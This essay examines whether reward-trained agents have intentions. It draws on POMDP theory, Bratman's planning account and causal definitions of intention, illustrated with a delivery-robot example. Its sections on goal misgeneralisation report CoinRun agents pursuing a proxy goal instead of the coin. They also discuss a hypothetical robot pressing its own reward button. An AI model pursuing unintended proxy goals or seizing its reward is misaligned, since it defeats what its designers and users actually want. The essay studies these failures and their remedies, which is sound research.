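# Whether reward-maximising agents have intentions, and how their goals should be represented

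## Reward, partial observation and intention

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent takes actions, a reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and training adjusts the agent until its choices earn a high total reward. Researchers use this method to produce agents that play games, drive vehicles and control robots. When an agent causes something, including something nobody asked for, people want to know whether it meant to, as they would with a person. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that question has a good answer for a program trained this way.

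*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of an autonomous car that hits a pedestrian crossing the road to distinguish intentional harm from negligent design and accidents. Cano Córdoba and colleagues think it plausible that manufacturers should be held to a higher standard for agents that harm intentionally, so investigators need to tell these cases apart. The car's limited view of its surroundings makes this harder. If its camera mistook the pedestrian for a shadow, the car may have hit her while its software was doing all it could to avoid people, and to a bystander this would look much like a car hitting her on purpose.

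### States, policies and beliefs

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward. What happens next depends only on the present state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in, though it may be very unsure what its actions will do.

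A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. In an MDP the agent observes the state itself, so a policy π simply pairs each state with an action. The value function is the total reward to expect from a state onward under a given policy:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. An optimal policy maximises this value in every state.

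An agent that already has T and R can calculate such a policy, but a learning agent usually has neither. A model-based agent learns to predict what its actions cause and plans with those predictions. A model-free agent learns a policy or values directly from the rewards it collects, without learning to make such predictions. This difference matters for intention because intending something seems to involve expecting one's action to help bring it about, and a model-free agent may store only how much reward has followed each action.

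In a partially observable MDP (POMDP) the agent no longer sees the state. It receives an observation o, and an observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of that observation when action a has led to state s′. An agent that responded only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike, which Kaelbling and colleagues consider a poor way to cross an office building. It does better to remember. The memory they give it is a belief state b, a probability distribution over the hidden states, which the agent updates by Bayes' theorem after each action and observation:

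b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum, this time over the old states s, uses the old belief to predict the probability of each new state after the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In one of their examples, a robot stands somewhere in a row of four squares. It recognises only the third, the goal, and starts out equally likely to be in any of the other three. Each attempt to move east works nine times in ten and otherwise sends the robot west. After one such attempt it does not see the goal, which rules out the third square, and the belief is now 0.1 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After another attempt, still with no goal in sight, the belief in the fourth square is 0.736.

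A correct belief state contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the present state, so the agent can forget the history and treat its belief as the state of a new, fully observable MDP. The reward for an action in this new problem is the average of R(s, a) weighted by b(s). Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks odd, because the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing it is in a good state. They reply that beliefs computed from a correct model match the true probabilities, so the believed reward is the true expected reward. This reply covers only agents with a correct model. It is also hard to apply to large problems, where, as Rodriguez, Parr and Koller point out, agents cannot feasibly compute or even represent a full belief state and must use approximations.

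### A delivery robot with an unreliable sensor

The following example recurs throughout, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A robot carries medicine to a patient who is equally likely to be in the left or the right room. The robot may look once, for a reward of −2, with a sensor that points to the correct room 80% of the time. Entering the patient's room gives a reward of +10, entering the other gives −10, and either ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted.

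Say the robot looks and the sensor points left. Looking does not move the patient, so only the observation part of the update does any work, and the belief in "left" becomes

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

Looking and then following the sensor is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 4. Entering without looking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, and looking and then going against the sensor is worth −8. The optimal policy is to look and go where the sensor points.

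Looking first is worthwhile only while the robot is unsure. If a nurse had told the robot that the patient was on the left with probability q, going straight in would be worth 20q − 10. Once q exceeds 0.7, this is more than the 4 expected from looking first, so the robot should skip the look. The model treats looking and entering as the same kind of action. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this an important feature of POMDPs, since in general every action both changes the world and gives the agent information.

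Their best-known example has the same structure, but with higher stakes. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one (−100) and a reward behind the other (+10). It may listen as often as it likes, with a reward of −1 each time, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should listen again. A second growl from the left raises its belief that the tiger is on the left to about 0.97, and the expected reward of opening the right-hand door to about +6.7.

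The delivery robot, following the best policy available to it, enters the wrong room in one run out of five. Hardly anyone would say that it meant to go there, even though it caused that outcome and its belief state had given the outcome a probability of 0.2.

### Wanting, foreseeing and intending

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) observes that he can desire both to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, without being irrational. He would be irrational if he *intended* both. A goal, as used here, is a condition or ordering of outcomes that behaviour is organised to satisfy. An intention is an aim for the sake of which an agent acts, and some accounts also require commitment to a plan. The robot's behaviour is organised around reaching the patient, which can be true without the robot being committed to anything.

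Intention also differs from foresight. Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, starts from the natural view that a person can have either without the other: a woman may intend to stop at the bookstore on her way home without believing that she will, or believe that she will skip it without intending to. A side effect is something an agent causes, perhaps foreseeably, but neither for its own sake nor as a means. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, and the loss of the car is a side effect. Lawyers would say that he lacked *direct* intent to destroy the car, although the wider notion of *indirect* intent includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends.

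The robot's wrong turns resemble another of their cases, in which a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. The surgery kills the patient, and although the surgeon had good reason to expect this, it was trying to save the patient. So the probability of an outcome isn't enough to determine whether an agent intended it. The patient's death was likely but unintended, while Bob intended to collect insurance money that the insurer might well have refused to pay.

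Bratman argues that an intention is more than a suitable combination of desires and beliefs, because people are planning creatures and plans have functions that desires and beliefs lack. An intention *settles* what to do, sometimes between equally attractive options. It *persists*, in that the agent treats the matter as closed unless something reopens it. It also guides *means-end reasoning*. In Cariani's example from *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, someone who intends to cook pasta on Saturday is under pressure to form a further intention to buy the ingredients. And an intention *excludes* incompatible options, because an agent's intentions should fit together into one plan that could be carried out if the agent's beliefs are true. In his later book, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, so the cook can settle on pasta before deciding how many grams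 of cheese to buy.

This is a demanding notion, and Bratman does not require it of every intentional act. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, knowing that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. He tries for both and hits the first through skill, in the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. But he cannot have *intended* to hit it, because by symmetry he would also have intended to hit the second, and he knew that the two were incompatible. An agent may therefore do something intentionally without having an intention to do it. Ward and colleagues are concerned with another notion, the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from both intentional action and intentions for the future. So a reinforcement learning agent that does not meet Bratman's conditions may still have intentions in a less demanding sense.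 Critics have also used reinforcement learning to argue against Bratman's account.

In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque formalised the planning account of intention in logic. They define intention in terms of choice (or goal) and commitment, and define commitment by when an agent may drop a goal. An agent has a persistent goal, their central concept, when it believes that some condition is false now, has chosen that the condition be true later, and will not give up that choice until it believes either that the condition has come true or that it never will. An agent need not have persistent goals for the foreseen side effects of its plan, so the logic does not require it to intend everything it expects to cause. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* describes this strict form as fanatical commitment and contrasts it with a relativized form, in which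 the agent may also drop the goal when it believes that specified conditions hold.

The delivery robot's episode is too short to test persistence, so suppose we extend it. The robot sees the sensor point left and sets off, then receives a free second reading that points right. The two readings cancel, its belief returns to 0.5, and the optimal policy no longer favours the left room. An agent with the persistent goal of being in the left room would keep going, because it believes neither that it has arrived nor that it cannot arrive. An agent with the persistent goal that the patient get the medicine could turn round without abandoning that goal. Whether the robot looks committed therefore depends on which goal we ascribe to it, and the optimal policy does not determine that.

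### Intentions written in the program, and policies without them

Bratman's theory also became a software design. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) noted in *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* that AI planning research looked for actions that would achieve a given goal, while decision theory compared a given set of alternatives. They wanted one agent to do both with limited computing power. The result was the belief-desire-intention (BDI) approach. As Cariani describes their architecture, the program stores beliefs, desires, intentions structured into plans, and a library of known plans. Means-end reasoning proposes options, a filter removes those that conflict with the current plans, and deliberation chooses from the rest and adds the choice to the stored intentions. A separate override can keep an option that the filter would otherwise remove.

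Pollack and Ringuette tested this in Tileworld, a grid on which an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear. They meant it as an abstract version of a robot delivering messages around an office. Their override readmits a new hole for consideration when it is worth more than the current one by a fixed number of points. Cariani finds the rule too closely tied to the game, but it shows how concrete a commitment can be in such a program. The commitment is stored at an address in memory, and the programmer can change a number that sets how firmly the agent keeps to it. Kinny and Georgeff varied this firmness in a similar world. Agents that never reconsidered an intention before completing it did better than agents that reconsidered at every tick when the world changed slowly, but worse when it changed very fast.

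Cano Córdoba and colleagues note that investigating a crash is easy when the agent is a BDI agent, because the investigator can read its intentions directly from the code. This works because the data structure labelled "intentions" filters the agent's options and prompts further plans. She would learn nothing from a list with the same label that had no influence on action.

Some researchers have tried to combine BDI software with POMDP planning. Schut and colleagues built a POMDP-based model of an agent that decides whether to keep its current intention or deliberate again. Cariani has similar doubts about this model and their simpler one, whose rough estimates of the value of deliberation he finds somewhat arbitrary. The BDI and POMDP approaches are also in tension. Kaelbling and colleagues treat a plan as a mapping from situations to actions that covers whatever may happen, while Bratman's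 partial plans are for agents that cannot work out anything so complete. Pollack and Ringuette conceded that a separate filter may be redundant where deliberation is extremely simple. The delivery robot's deliberation is about as simple as deliberation gets, and since its plan already covers every contingency, an intention would have nothing left to settle.

The agent's policy consists of three rules: look first, enter the left room if the sensor points left, and enter the right room if it points right. A model-free learner could arrive at these rules by trial and error. The rules don't refer to the patient, the medicine or a probability of 0.8. The reward function used in training did refer to the patient's room, but the finished policy runs without it.

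More memory does not by itself help. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the optimal policy for the tiger problem can be compressed into a small graph whose nodes count growls. The agent keeps listening until it has heard two more growls on one side than on the other, or five more if its hearing is only 65% reliable. It acts optimally by tracking its current node and never stores a belief state. Someone inspecting the graph would find a counter, and would have to know about the doors and the tiger to see that the counter stands in for a belief.

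In a large neural network, even the counter would be hard to find. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say that intentions are "not explicitly present" in learned models. Ward and colleagues object, for a related reason, to BDI frameworks, which usually take intention as a primitive and do not easily accommodate statistical learning. Biehl and Virgo (2022) go further in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. They allow a machine to be interpreted as having beliefs and a goal if its internal states change as Bayesian beliefs should and its actions are optimal given those beliefs. On their account, the hidden states and the goal belong to the interpretation and need not exist in the machine. If they are right, a search through the robot's memory might not find a stored goal even when we can properly say that the robot has one.

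## Whether being trained on reward is enough for having an intention

The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Sutton and Barto, describes a learning agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan quote this in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) to support treating learning as continual adaptation. If the description is literally true, every such agent has at least one intention, to get more reward. But people who call an agent "reward-maximising" may mean quite different things.

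People who say that an agent maximises reward may mean that reward *shaped* it during training, that it *calculates* the expected reward of its options before it acts, or only that it *behaves as if* it were maximising reward, whatever goes on inside it. A delivery robot that learned its three rules by trial and error was shaped by reward and behaves as if it maximised reward, but it need not calculate anything when it acts. Programmers could instead give a robot the full model, and it could work out before moving that looking first is worth 4 and going straight in is worth 0. That robot would calculate expected reward without having learned from any. If an engineer typed in the three rules, her robot would behave like the other two even though its program never used reward.

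The boundary between shaping and calculating is not perfectly sharp. Q-learning, a common model-free method, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. The agent therefore compares expected rewards without predicting the events that would lead to them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan complain that the field struggles to define "model-based" and "model-free" precisely.

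### The case for intention without planning

Ashton and Franklin argued in 2025 that model-free agents can intend outcomes. They acknowledge that this may sound odd, since people usually associate intent with some planning and a causal model of the world. But some harms, such as deception, are defined partly by intent, so anyone who wants to prevent those harms needs a way to recognise intent.

Some accounts of intention in artificial agents draw on tests made for people. The legal philosopher Antony Duff holds that someone intends a result if she wants it, believes that her action may bring it about, and acts because of that desire and belief. He also proposes a test of failure, by which she intends a result if her action would have failed, from her own point of view, had the result not come about. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, his arson fails if the insurer refuses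 to pay, but not if Alice's car survives the fire.

The delivery robot does fairly well on the test of failure while it is still learning. When it enters the wrong room, it receives a reward of −10, and the training algorithm makes that choice less likely next time. Scuffing the floor on the way has no such effect. Once training has stopped, entering the wrong room changes nothing in the robot, and only the people who run it register a failure.

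The psychologists Quillien and German offer a simpler definition of how ordinary people use the word "intentionally", which doesn't mention planning. They propose that people judge that someone did X intentionally to the extent that X depended causally on how much she wanted it to happen, or not to happen. The robot's destination depended on its reward function, since a reward for entering the other room would have produced the opposite policy. If the reward function counts as what the robot wants, then the robot goes to the patient intentionally. But that is a substantial assumption, and much of the dispute is about whether it holds.

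Ashton's definition of direct intent, written with algorithms in mind, requires that the agent could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, estimates that the action could cause the result, and aims at the result. A model-free agent has alternatives and may well observe the result, but it is harder to find its own estimate of whether the action could cause that result.

The argument from habitual action is that a lack of planning alone doesn't rule out intention in a model-free agent. An experienced driver brakes at a red light automatically, without working out what would happen otherwise, yet she brakes intentionally. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* points out that Sutton and Barto's textbook likens model-free learning to habit. However, the textbook likens model-based learning to goal-directed behaviour, which seems more likely to involve intention.

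I think the analogy is weaker than it first appears, because the driver can do more than follow her habit. If she learns that the lights are broken, she can consider what braking is for and drive differently at once. If the medicine turns out to be harmful and someone corrects the reward function, a robot that calculates expected reward can stay out of the patient's room immediately, but a model-free robot will keep delivering the medicine until enough bad outcomes have retrained it.

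 Habits in people may count as intentional only because of the understanding behind them.

Ashton and Franklin concede that a model-free agent may count as intentional only together with its training environment. The reward function and the corrections after a wrong turn both belong to training, so the combined system has something like a desire and a response to failure. But this is a large concession, because an investigator who asks whether a car meant to hit a pedestrian is asking about the car on the road, and the manufacturer may have switched training off before selling it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame. If so, we should expect the answer to depend on whether the system includes the training environment, but the investigator still has to choose which system to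 assess.

### Training as part of the agent's history

Training can matter to whether a system is an agent without being part of the agent. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a system is an agent if it learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how an output contributes to later success.

Q-learning has this sensitivity. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken in the direction of an error term:

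R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in the new state. Suppose the delivery robot has learned that entering the room to which the sensor points is worth 6 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10), while its estimate for looking is still 0. When it next looks, the error is −2 + 6 − 0 = 4, so the algorithm raises the estimate. Looking never brings a positive reward by itself, so the robot learns to look because of what looking makes possible, even though it stores no prediction that a sensor reading will follow.

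Butlin contrasts this with AlexNet, an image classifier that learned from correctly labelled pictures. Its outputs don't affect which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to produce one output for the sake of a later one. He concludes that AlexNet isn't an agent, but that even very simple reinforcement learners are, such as Monte Carlo control, which just averages the total reward that followed each past choice.

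On this view, two systems can behave identically even though only one is an agent. A robot whose makers have frozen its policy is still an agent because its actions result from the right kind of learning, but a second robot that learned to copy the first from examples of its behaviour is not. Biehl and Virgo ask only whether a machine's states and actions fit an interpretation, so they would treat the two robots alike if their internal states also changed in the same way.

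Minimal agency of this kind is less than intention. Butlin treats planning and reflection on one's motives as features of human agency that agents in general do not need. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he later argues that systems which use a model to search forward through possible futures can do something that might reasonably be called acting for reasons. That argument relies on the agent calculating, whereas his case for minimal agency needs only the right history of training.

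### What a model-free agent could believe

Duff's account of intention requires a belief that the action may bring about the result, and an agent that cannot predict the effects of its actions seems to have no such belief. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) argues that the essential property of agency is the ability to form counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. By that standard, a purely model-free system isn't an agent, let alone one with intentions.

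A defender could reply that value estimates are predictions too. The 4 that the robot assigns to looking is a correct prediction of reward, but of nothing else. It would be just as correct if looking led to a parcel instead of a patient. If value estimates are the robot's only beliefs, it can intend only to get reward, not to help the patient or harm anyone. The reply would give the manufacturer of a model-free car an easy defence in court. The objection is weaker against large networks, which may learn to predict outcomes even if nobody designed them to.

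On the planning view, an intention must also settle what the agent will do, and it must persist. Many model-free agents are feedforward networks, which have no memory between steps and so cannot store a commitment. Such an agent may head in one direction for a whole episode, but only because it makes the same choice afresh at every step. It may still act intentionally in the weaker sense that Bratman allows for his video-game player.

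### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

The arguments for intention so far depend on treating the reward function as the agent's desire. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects this treatment. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing its task than complete the task without reward, and argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents.

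Turner gives the example of a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were probably about trash and bins. Later the robot learns that the button produces the reward and that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because training never strengthened any computation about getting reward. On his account, reward produced the robot's dispositions without becoming what the robot aims at.

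Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this does not mean they aim at reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce creatures that aim at genetic fitness. Selecting for reward also selects, equally strongly, for whatever reliably accompanies it. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms end up with an optimal policy, but Turner replies that these theorems require far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

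The essay makes a conceptual argument without experiments, and in 2023 Turner added a note limiting it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. Critics doubt the argument even for these methods. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward *is* the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A model-free method might train a network that carries out its own search for reward. Turner has since withdrawn one supporting argument, that agents would learn the concept of reward too late in training for it to become their main goal. Language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

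Turner's argument shows that an agent shaped by reward does not necessarily aim at reward, so the easiest way of finding the desire that Duff's test requires is unavailable. The argument does not show that trained agents lack intentions, and the trash robot might well intend to put trash in the bin.

### The agents that ran past the coin

The aim an agent learns can also differ from the outcome that earned the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end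 of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), testing an agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% achieved by a program that just moved and jumped to the right. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also investigated what the agent was pursuing instead. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value of situations. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values to the end of the level than to anywhere else, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through, although the critic rated the position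 just in front of the wall highest. The value estimates therefore suggested that the agent wanted to reach the wall, while its behaviour suggested that it wanted to move right.

The reward function was correct throughout, so a badly chosen reward cannot explain the failure. During training, an agent pursuing the coin and an agent moving right would have behaved alike, so the reward did not favour either. In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), although its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered.

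These results agree with Turner's view that an agent does not automatically adopt the goal it is rewarded for reaching. They don't test his main claim, because even an agent that had learned to pursue the coin wherever it lay would not have been a reward optimizer in his sense.

It is less clear that the CoinRun agent *intended* to reach the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues speak only of its "behavioral objective". Their formal definition compares how well the agent's path is explained by its pursuing some goal and by its being a "device" that follows a fixed rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the goal explanation is better and the reward is low. In a small grid world, the method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. Langosco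 and colleagues admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition leaves "low reward" unspecified. Even without these problems, the definition would establish only that the agent behaves as if it had a goal.

Duff's test of failure doesn't settle the matter either. Armstrong and colleagues show their agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it. It is hard to name any result that the agent is trying and failing to achieve.

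When a robot's sensor is unreliable, it may be impossible to tell from the robot's behaviour whether it has a wrong goal or a wrong belief. Suppose someone rewires the delivery robot's sensor to point to the wrong room 80% of the time. A robot that is trying to reach the patient and still trusts the sensor will follow it, and so will a robot that learned only to enter whichever room the sensor indicates. Both take the same paths, although the first has a mistaken belief and the second has a different goal.

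### What later work changed

More varied training often prevents the problem in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level during training, and the agent then went for coins wherever they were.

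In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that training on a few levels that distinguish the true goal from a proxy, such as "go to the corner", may not be enough to rule out a policy that pursues the proxy. Suppose these levels make up a fraction α of the training levels, and the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, and training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, it may stop at this one. The theorem doesn't establish how often this will happen.

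Their remedy is to train the agent against an adversary that looks for levels where the agent's regret, the shortfall from the best possible result, is greatest. A policy within ε of the best by this standard loses at most ε on average, whatever mixture of levels it meets later. For partially observable problems, the bound must also allow for regret that no policy could avoid. A delivery robot that knew the right room would earn 10, but ours, which doesn't know it, can expect at most 4, so its regret is at least 6. In grid-world experiments, adversarial training made agents more robust but did not always find the ideal policy. The approach also assumes that designers can generate the distinguishing levels and reward the agent correctly in them.

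Armstrong and colleagues instead used images from the new levels, without rewards, to construct two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose between them, the retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of both. The method is proprietary and its developers ran the test themselves, so this is limited evidence that it works. But it illustrates the problem well, because a person had to choose between goals that the original rewards did not distinguish.

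### Does planning leave room for intentions?

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses reinforcement learning to challenge the planning view of intention. It disputes Bratman's claims that intentions precede planning and end deliberation, and that forming an intention prompts a switch from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. The challenge concerns agents that calculate with a model, so it doesn't support the claim that a model-free agent has intentions.

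The abstract defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. In experiments with two successive choices, people's first choices reflect both which alternatives are likely to come next and what those alternatives are worth. This suggests that people simulate the whole sequence before choosing. If so, planning is deliberation, and an intention cannot come before it. An agent also considers ends and means together, since it estimates the value of getting a drink by simulating ways to get it. The simulation can include details as fine as arm movements, grouped into options, which are policies with a rule for when they end.

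A defender of Bratman could answer that this conclusion follows partly from the definition of "planning". If planning is the simulation that precedes a choice, then no intention comes before it. Bratman's cook, however, decides on pasta first and later works out how much cheese to use. The abstract's evidence shows that people consider means when choosing ends, but not that they reconsider what to have for dinner whenever they think about the cheese. Someone with limited time has good reason not to reconsider, as Kinny and Georgeff's results for slowly changing worlds suggest.

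The critics could reply that a simulation can count the effort of further thinking as a disadvantage, which would explain, without a separate state of intention, why an agent sometimes leaves a decision alone. The two sides would then disagree about cases in which a new calculation favours changing course even after counting that effort. An agent governed only by the calculation should change course, whereas one with an intention may carry on because it treats the matter as settled.

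## A causal test of which outcomes an agent intends

We can ask what an agent acted *for* even if it cannot treat a matter as settled. One way to find out is to imagine that the result was guaranteed and consider whether the agent would still have acted. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she would not bother if they were bound to grow anyway. Ward and colleagues base their definition of intention on this idea. Bob intends to get the insurance money when he burns down his garage, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He does not intend to destroy Alice's car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

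To apply this test to a program, we need a causal model that lets us hold one consequence of an action fixed while changing the action.

### Variables, arrows and settings

Ward and colleagues use structural causal influence models, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used to study what trained systems have an incentive to control. Each model is a diagram in which arrows between variables represent causal influence. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables describe what the agent chooses, and utility variables hold the numbers whose expected sum the agent tries to maximise. An arrow into a decision variable means the agent can observe the variable at the arrow's start before choosing.

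Each chance or utility variable has a function that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and from a random input, called an exogenous variable. A decision has no function until the agent supplies one, called its policy. A *setting* is an assignment of values to all the exogenous variables. It is the model's only source of randomness, and together with the policy it determines the value of every other variable.

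Intervening on a variable means replacing its function, for instance with a fixed value, and recomputing whatever depends on it. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a system chooses posts to show a user. The posts influence her opinions, and both influence how often she clicks. We can use the model to calculate how often she would click on the post she actually saw if she held the opinions that a different post would have given her.

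Both groups consider only models with a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so we can model the delivery robot this way. The exogenous variables are the patient's room and whether the sensor points correctly, which gives four settings. The robot's choice of policy influences whether it reaches the patient (+10 or −10) and whether it uses battery charge to look, which we can take the −2 to represent.

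### From affecting a variable to causing an outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already defined intention with causal models in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Their agent assigns a probability to each situation it might be in and a utility to each possible outcome. Suppose we fix some variables at the values the agent's action would give them. The agent *intends to affect* all of these variables if some alternative action would then be at least as good as its own, and fixing only some of them would not be enough to make this true.

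The definition uses sets of variables because people can have several reasons at once. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him, ignoring the risk of jail. If either victim were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. He loses his reason only if both would die whatever he did, so he intends to affect both deaths. If he gained only from Rufus's death, he would lose his reason if Rufus were going to die anyway, and Sibella's death would be a side effect.

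Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then say that an agent intends a particular outcome if it intends to affect the variable, considers the outcome possible, and expects no other possible value of that variable to be better. By this definition, the robotic surgeon intended to affect whether its patient lived, but did not intend the patient's death.

Ward and colleagues object that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can pick out an outcome the agent cannot influence. Suppose a recommendation algorithm gets utility when a user watches, and gets the most when she falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot cause. Because that outcome is best, the definition implies that the algorithm intends her to fall asleep with the app running, and does not intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations cause.

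They remedy this by tying intentions to outcomes in particular settings. In one example, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. He intentionally causes them to go east in settings where the minefield is to the east. If his signal is lost and a submarine happens to choose the minefield, he doesn't intentionally cause that, since it would have happened whatever he sent.

Their full definition takes an agent with policy π and a reference set of other policies that it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of some variables O in a setting e if:

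1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and for each variable in Y a set of settings, such that e is among the settings for every variable in O.
2. For some policy π′ in the reference set, E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with each variable in Y fixed, in its chosen settings, at the value it would have under π].
3. No smaller set of variables or settings satisfies the inequality in clause 2.

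Clause 2 describes when the agent loses its reason to prefer π to π′. Clause 3 removes anything that played no part in that reason.

### Checking the delivery robot

The robot's policy is to look and follow the sensor, which has an expected reward of 4. The alternative is to enter the left room without looking, which has an expected reward of 0. The last column of this table shows how much the alternative's expected reward changes if we fix whether the patient gets the medicine, one setting at a time.

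| Patient | Sensor | Probability | Look and follow | Enter left | Effect of fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | correct | 0.4 | succeeds | succeeds | 0 |
| left | wrong | 0.1 | fails | succeeds | −2 |
| right | correct | 0.4 | succeeds | fails | +8 |
| right | wrong | 0.1 | fails | fails | 0 |

If we fix the result in all four settings, entering blind is worth 0 − 2 + 8 = 6. It now succeeds as often as the robot's own policy and saves the battery charge. Since 6 is more than 4, clause 2 holds, which is enough to show that the robot intends, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, to affect whether it reaches the patient.

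Clause 3 does not hold yet, because a smaller set of settings is enough. Fixing success only where the patient is on the right and the sensor is correct makes entering blind worth 8, while fixing nothing makes it worth 0. The smallest set therefore contains only that setting, and there the robot intentionally reaches the patient. The set excludes settings with the patient on the left because entering left would have succeeded there anyway. If we add "enter right without looking" to the reference set, the same calculation applies when the patient is on the left and the sensor is correct, so the robot intentionally reaches the patient whenever the sensor is correct. It never intentionally enters the wrong room, because fixing a failure never makes entering blind more attractive.

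If we fix only the battery cost, entering blind is worth −2, or between −2 and 0 when we fix the cost in only some settings. Clause 2 fails, but clause 1 lets us add other variables. If we fix both the battery cost and the delivery result in every setting, entering blind is worth 6 − 2 = 4, which is just enough. But fixing the delivery result alone is also enough, so clause 3 rules out the battery cost as an intended outcome. It is a side effect, even though the robot's model predicts it with certainty.

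The definition covers only direct intent, so foreseen side effects never count as intended, however terrible they are. Ward and colleagues use Ashton's requirements for a definition of algorithmic intent as a checklist. Ashton gives the example of someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it, and holds that the bomber *indirectly* intends to murder the people on board. A court that wanted to hold a manufacturer to a standard that includes indirect intent would need a further test.

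### Means, ends and the shape of the diagram

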